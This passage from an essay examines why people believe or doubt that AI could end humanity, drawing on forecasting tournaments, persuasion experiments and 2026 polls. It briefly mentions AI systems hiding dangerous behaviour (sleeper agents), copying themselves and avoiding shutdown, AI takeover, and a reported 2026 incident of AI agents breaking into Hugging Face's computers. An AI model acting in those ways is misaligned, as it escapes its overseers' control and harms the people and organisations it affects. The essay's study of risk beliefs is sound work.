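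But the history can also support the opposite conclusion. The fear spread just after machine guns and mass production had killed people on a scale nobody alive had seen, which was good evidence that weapons were getting deadlier. One of the essay's examples is T. A. Rickard, a writer on mining who warned in 1932 that civilisation might be destroyed by its own inventions. He didn't name a weapon, but thirteen years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs. Rickard was right about the trend without knowing the mechanism, although civilisation has survived so far. The essay accepts that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning.

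### When a psychological explanation counts

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. But a psychological explanation can show that somebody's belief is poor evidence. Bathroom scales stuck at 70 kilos show 70 whoever stands on them. Somebody who steps on them may weigh 70 kilos, but the reading is no reason to think so. Likewise, a person's opinion is no evidence about AI if they would hold it whatever the facts were.

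Most opinions are only partly stuck, and Bayes' rule shows how much that matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company's spokesman would call its AI safe 90% of the time if it was, and 80% of the time if it was dangerous. A listener who started with a 10% chance of danger should then move to

0.80 × 0.10 / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.08 / 0.89 ≈ 9%

If an independent inspector would call a safe system safe just as often, but would call a dangerous one safe only 20% of the time, the same reassurance from her should lower the estimate to about 2%. The spokesman's salary doesn't make the AI dangerous, but it makes his reassurance very weak evidence that the AI is safe. A warning from a campaigner who would warn about any new technology is equally weak evidence of danger.

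One way to test whether a belief responds to evidence is to ask what the person would expect to see if they were wrong. Some believers treat an AI's bad behaviour as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof that it's hiding something. But if bad behaviour is evidence of danger, good behaviour must be at least slight evidence against it, although the sleeper agents experiment is a reason to think that evidence is weak. A doubter makes the same mistake if he cites AI's arithmetic errors as evidence that it isn't intelligent and then, once it stops making them, says that arithmetic never required intelligence.

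Pinker and Alexander both do fairly well by this test. Pinker has admitted that he underestimated language models. Alexander put the chance of extinction at 33% in his reply to Cowen and, according to IT之家, at 20% in June 2026. Alexander also wrote angrily that he would have liked to challenge Pinker to a duel, but he answered Pinker's arguments first.

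## Find out what changes people's minds

If people doubt that AI could end humanity because they can't imagine it, a vivid picture of the catastrophe should make them more worried. If they doubt it because nobody has told them how it would happen, a clear explanation should worry them more, even if it's dull. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches directly. But forecasters have spent months trying to persuade one another about AI, researchers have measured how headlines and talks affect people's views, and pollsters asked about AI before and after the incidents of 2026.

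### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, partly to see whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could change each other's minds. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They discussed the questions in teams, with prizes for doing well, and the organisers hoped their views would converge.

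AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the risk from AI at the end. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, the figure Carissa Véliz quotes. For any catastrophe caused by AI, including extinction, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

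Scott Alexander suggested an explanation in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Many participants might never have come across the arguments about AI, and a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. If so, we can't learn much from the tournament about doubters who understand the case.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a much smaller group, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and other well-informed people who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

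The sceptics read essays making the case for concern and asked questions of AI risk experts, including some from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
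| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity before 2100, median | 1% | 32% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years, median | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future, median | 2450 | 2045 |

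The two groups' medians moved slightly closer together, but the sceptics' mean fell, so whether the sceptics moved towards the worried group depends on which average we use. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they had done so because politicians and the public had started to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

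Another of the six had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover. In this study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a takeover that left people alive didn't count. This person's estimate of catastrophe may not have fallen under the wider definition, which includes a permanent loss of control.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why so few people changed their minds. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. The sceptics could explain instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment, and the commercial pressure on companies to be careless. They still thought that too many things would have to go wrong by 2100, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples.

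The sceptics could also imagine AI doing terrible harm. They gave a 30% chance that within a thousand years it would cause extinction, halve the population or make people miserable. They thought it 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They mostly expected the danger to come later, and it is hard to attribute that view to a failure of imagination.

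Some of the sceptics may have wanted a mechanism. One worried participant summarised their case as a "lack of very concrete story for everybody dying". But another thought the sceptics were arguing that a story about how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for a forecast. If so, a better story wouldn't have helped.

The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the gap. When asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity, the sceptics gave a median of 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe. The worried participants gave 32%, so the two groups still disagreed widely about a disaster that could leave billions of people alive.

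After all the discussion, the sceptics and the worried participants still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything that matters, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and they trusted long chains of theoretical reasoning more.

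This is the best evidence that informed people can hear the whole case and still doubt it. But it comes from 22 people whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, and most of the sceptics were professional-standard forecasters. Someone who knows the idea only from *The Terminator* might respond quite differently to 80 hours of reading.

### What the sceptics said would move them

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. The participants and organisers came up with about 250. For the most promising ones, they estimated how likely the event in question was by 2030 and how high they would put the risk if it happened.

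| Event by 2030 | Chance of it, according to the sceptics | Their estimate of existential catastrophe if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| AI causes two deadly incidents, the second worse than the first | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
| Experts expect someone to develop a technology that could cause extinction | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
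| Superforecasters as a group change their minds about AI risk | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| AI reaches a specified level at coding | 70% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

All the figures are medians, so the numbers in a row may come from different people, but the pattern is fairly clear. A demonstration of dangerous behaviour would multiply the sceptics' estimate by about ten, while better coding would leave it unchanged. The sceptics wanted evidence that the theory was coming true, which better coding doesn't provide.

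Both sides also cared a great deal about what people they trusted would think. For the worried participants, one of the most informative questions was whether respected alignment researchers would change their minds. The participants' median estimate would be 6% if the researchers did and about 32% if they didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably less because participants want to conform than because they would infer that their peers must have learned something new.

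No single event would have closed much of the gap. The best crux for bringing the two sides together, the one about outside testers, would on average have narrowed it from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. This may look like stubbornness, but probability limits how far anyone can expect to move. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event that would change someone's mind, then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

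A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1%, and would raise it to 1% if C happened, can't give C more than a 10% chance. A higher chance of C would by itself imply a risk above 0.1%, so his present estimate would be too low. Someone with a very low estimate must therefore think he's unlikely ever to have a much higher one, however open-minded he is.

### How the forecasts have fared

By the summer of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across the four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of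 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

The experts were less wrong about AI, but neither group was significantly more accurate over all 38 questions. Both were too hopeful about green technology. For example, they expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly was more accurate overall than it was for AI. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

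Most importantly for this dispute, people who forecast the short-term questions well were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others. The AI results should still make the superforecasters less confident about when dangerous AI might arrive, though they said progress in mathematics or coding would hardly change their estimate of the danger itself.

### Headlines, themes and stories

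An advantage of experiments with the public is that researchers can decide at random who sees what. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run between February and June 2024. In each, some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in style.

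Five alarming headlines about existential risk made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, which is 6 or 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale it was 0.31 points, only about 3% of the range, and was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. People still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

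Those headlines mixed testimony with imagery. They were also a poor test of the demand for a mechanism, because a headline and a few lines of text leave little room to explain one.

A message can also change what people do without changing what they believe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that, in every demographic group, existential risk was the weakest theme for getting people to act. Jobs and children were the strongest themes. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, so they had reason to care more about action than about people's probability estimates.

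They think warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and don't engage with dangers they have never experienced. Their test supports the claim that these warnings fail, but not their explanation of why. A father may ignore a message about extinction because he can't picture it, thinks it's unlikely, or can do something about his daughter's phone this evening but nothing about superintelligence.

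They also looked at online searches. After leading scientists and company heads signed a statement in May 2023 comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Real cases that any parent could understand seem to have had more effect than a statement from famous experts. But the suicides are a different kind of harm from extinction, as well as being easier to picture, and a person who searches for regulation hasn't necessarily become more worried about extinction.

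Stories do help people to think of more dangers. In *Telling Speculative Stories*, an experiment on AI in healthcare, people tried to name harms that an AI system might cause. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) reports that those who had no story concentrated on a few, with 79% of their answers about damage to health, loss of services or invasions of privacy. Those who read a story gave more varied answers, and those who also discussed one gave the most varied of all. The researchers measured the variety with Shannon entropy,

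H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in category i. It rose from 2.33 without a story to 2.93 with a story and 3.70 with a discussion. That is equivalent to answers spread evenly over about five, eight and thirteen categories, out of a possible seventeen.

This supports part of the imagination thesis, because a story helped people see dangers they had overlooked. But the researchers counted the kinds of harm people listed, without measuring how likely people thought each one was, and none of the harms was extinction. Breaking a risk into specific cases tends to raise people's estimates of its likelihood, so a longer list might well make them more worried, even if the items on it are unrealistic.

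### An evening at Harvard

Surveys at the Harvard event, where the audience was already very worried, also measured the effect of an hour of argument. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then took questions from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, including some objections Kestin had collected from colleagues, and from the audience for another 13. Of about 180 people, 89 answered the same questions before and after.

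Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer twice, but 29 went up and six went down. Those who had known little about the subject changed most, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows:

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
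| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

This fits the idea that some people doubt the risk because they haven't heard the case for it. It also fits the collaboration, since people who know the arguments well have little to learn from hearing them again. The 20% of experts who became less worried were only two people, so that result is weak evidence.

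The study had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study themselves. The newcomers became much more confident as well as more worried, after an evening in which one side had the main speaker. An equally good speaker for the other side might have left them reassured and just as confident.

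None of these studies isolates what changes people's minds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on treating AI as human, concludes that vivid descriptions of AI minds may affect people's fears, but that their causal role needs more research. A suitable experiment would give four groups the same expert estimate of the risk, followed by an account of a catastrophe. The account would be either vivid or dull, and would either explain every step or leave out the important ones. We could conclude that people had lacked a mechanism if the complete accounts raised their risk estimates even when dull, or that they had trouble imagining the catastrophe if the vivid accounts did so even with gaps.

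### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 were a rough version of this experiment. AI agents broke into outside companies' computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July, which gave people a real example to picture and showed one step in the mechanism. Coxon and other insiders added their warnings in September. If many doubters had been waiting for any of these kinds of evidence, the polls should have moved.

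Reuters/Ipsos polls found no such movement. About 62% of Americans were concerned about the threat from AI in both August 2025 and October 2026. But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals worried that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

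Both results could be right. The Reuters/Ipsos polls cover only the last 14 months, and much of the change among liberals may have happened earlier. A steady total can also hide large movements in opposite directions, as it did when Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) tracked how many people felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

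| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

The total was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but the share rose by ten points among Democrats and fell by ten among Republicans. Anyone who saw only the total would think hardly anybody had changed their mind.

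Pew's figures also cast doubt on whether the incidents changed liberals' minds. Pew did its 2026 survey in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. By then, concern among liberal Democrats had risen by 18 points since 2023, almost as much as the 19 points in YouGov's figures. Pew asked about daily life and YouGov about the end of humanity, so the two kinds of concern could have changed differently, but it seems likely that much of the rise in YouGov's figures also came before the incidents.

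Other polls show a similar pattern. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that by March 2026, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. In the YouGov survey about "a technology" ending the human race, also from before the incidents, 46% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. But in October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason, found that politics had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. That matches Pew's 2025 figures, in which the two parties were level.

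The starting date of the comparison also matters. In April 2023, 46% of people YouGov surveyed were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, and in November 43% were. In a late 2024 survey with almost the same wording, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, the figure was 36%. A comparison that began in 2024 would therefore show a larger rise than one that began in 2023, and might overstate the incidents' effect.

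Party politics explains the split between liberals and conservatives better than imagination does. Both could read about the same attack and resignations, but they heard different things from politicians they trusted. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea. In the POLITICO poll that month, The Blaze reported, 58% of people on the left and 44% on the right wanted to pause AI development, although equal shares of each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. People may be reacting partly to the proposed remedy, as they did in the experiment on global warming.

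None of these comparisons can show how the incidents affected anyone's beliefs. The pollsters generally asked different people each time, and they had no similar country without the attack to use as a comparison. The warnings came soon after the attack, during an election campaign in which AI was already an issue. Some respondents may never have heard of Hugging Face. Polling the same people in June and October, and asking what they had heard in between, could have shown more. Even then, people who follow news about AI may differ from other people. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, 13 points more than the public as a whole.

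### Decide in advance what would count

An individual can run a better test than the polls by writing down, before the evidence arrives, what would change their estimate and by how much. The sceptics in the collaboration did this by naming outside tests showing that an AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. The agents at Hugging Face are not known to have done all of this, so those sceptics could take the attack seriously without yet having to multiply their estimates by ten.

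Writing the numbers down also shows whether they are consistent. Suppose a man puts the risk at 1%. He says he would raise his estimate to 5% if independent testers caught an AI resisting shutdown when nobody had told it to, and lower it to 0.5% if five years of testing found nothing of the kind. These numbers are consistent under the formula for cruxes only if he gives the testers about an 11% chance of catching one. If he thinks the chance is 50%, his estimate should already be 2.75%.
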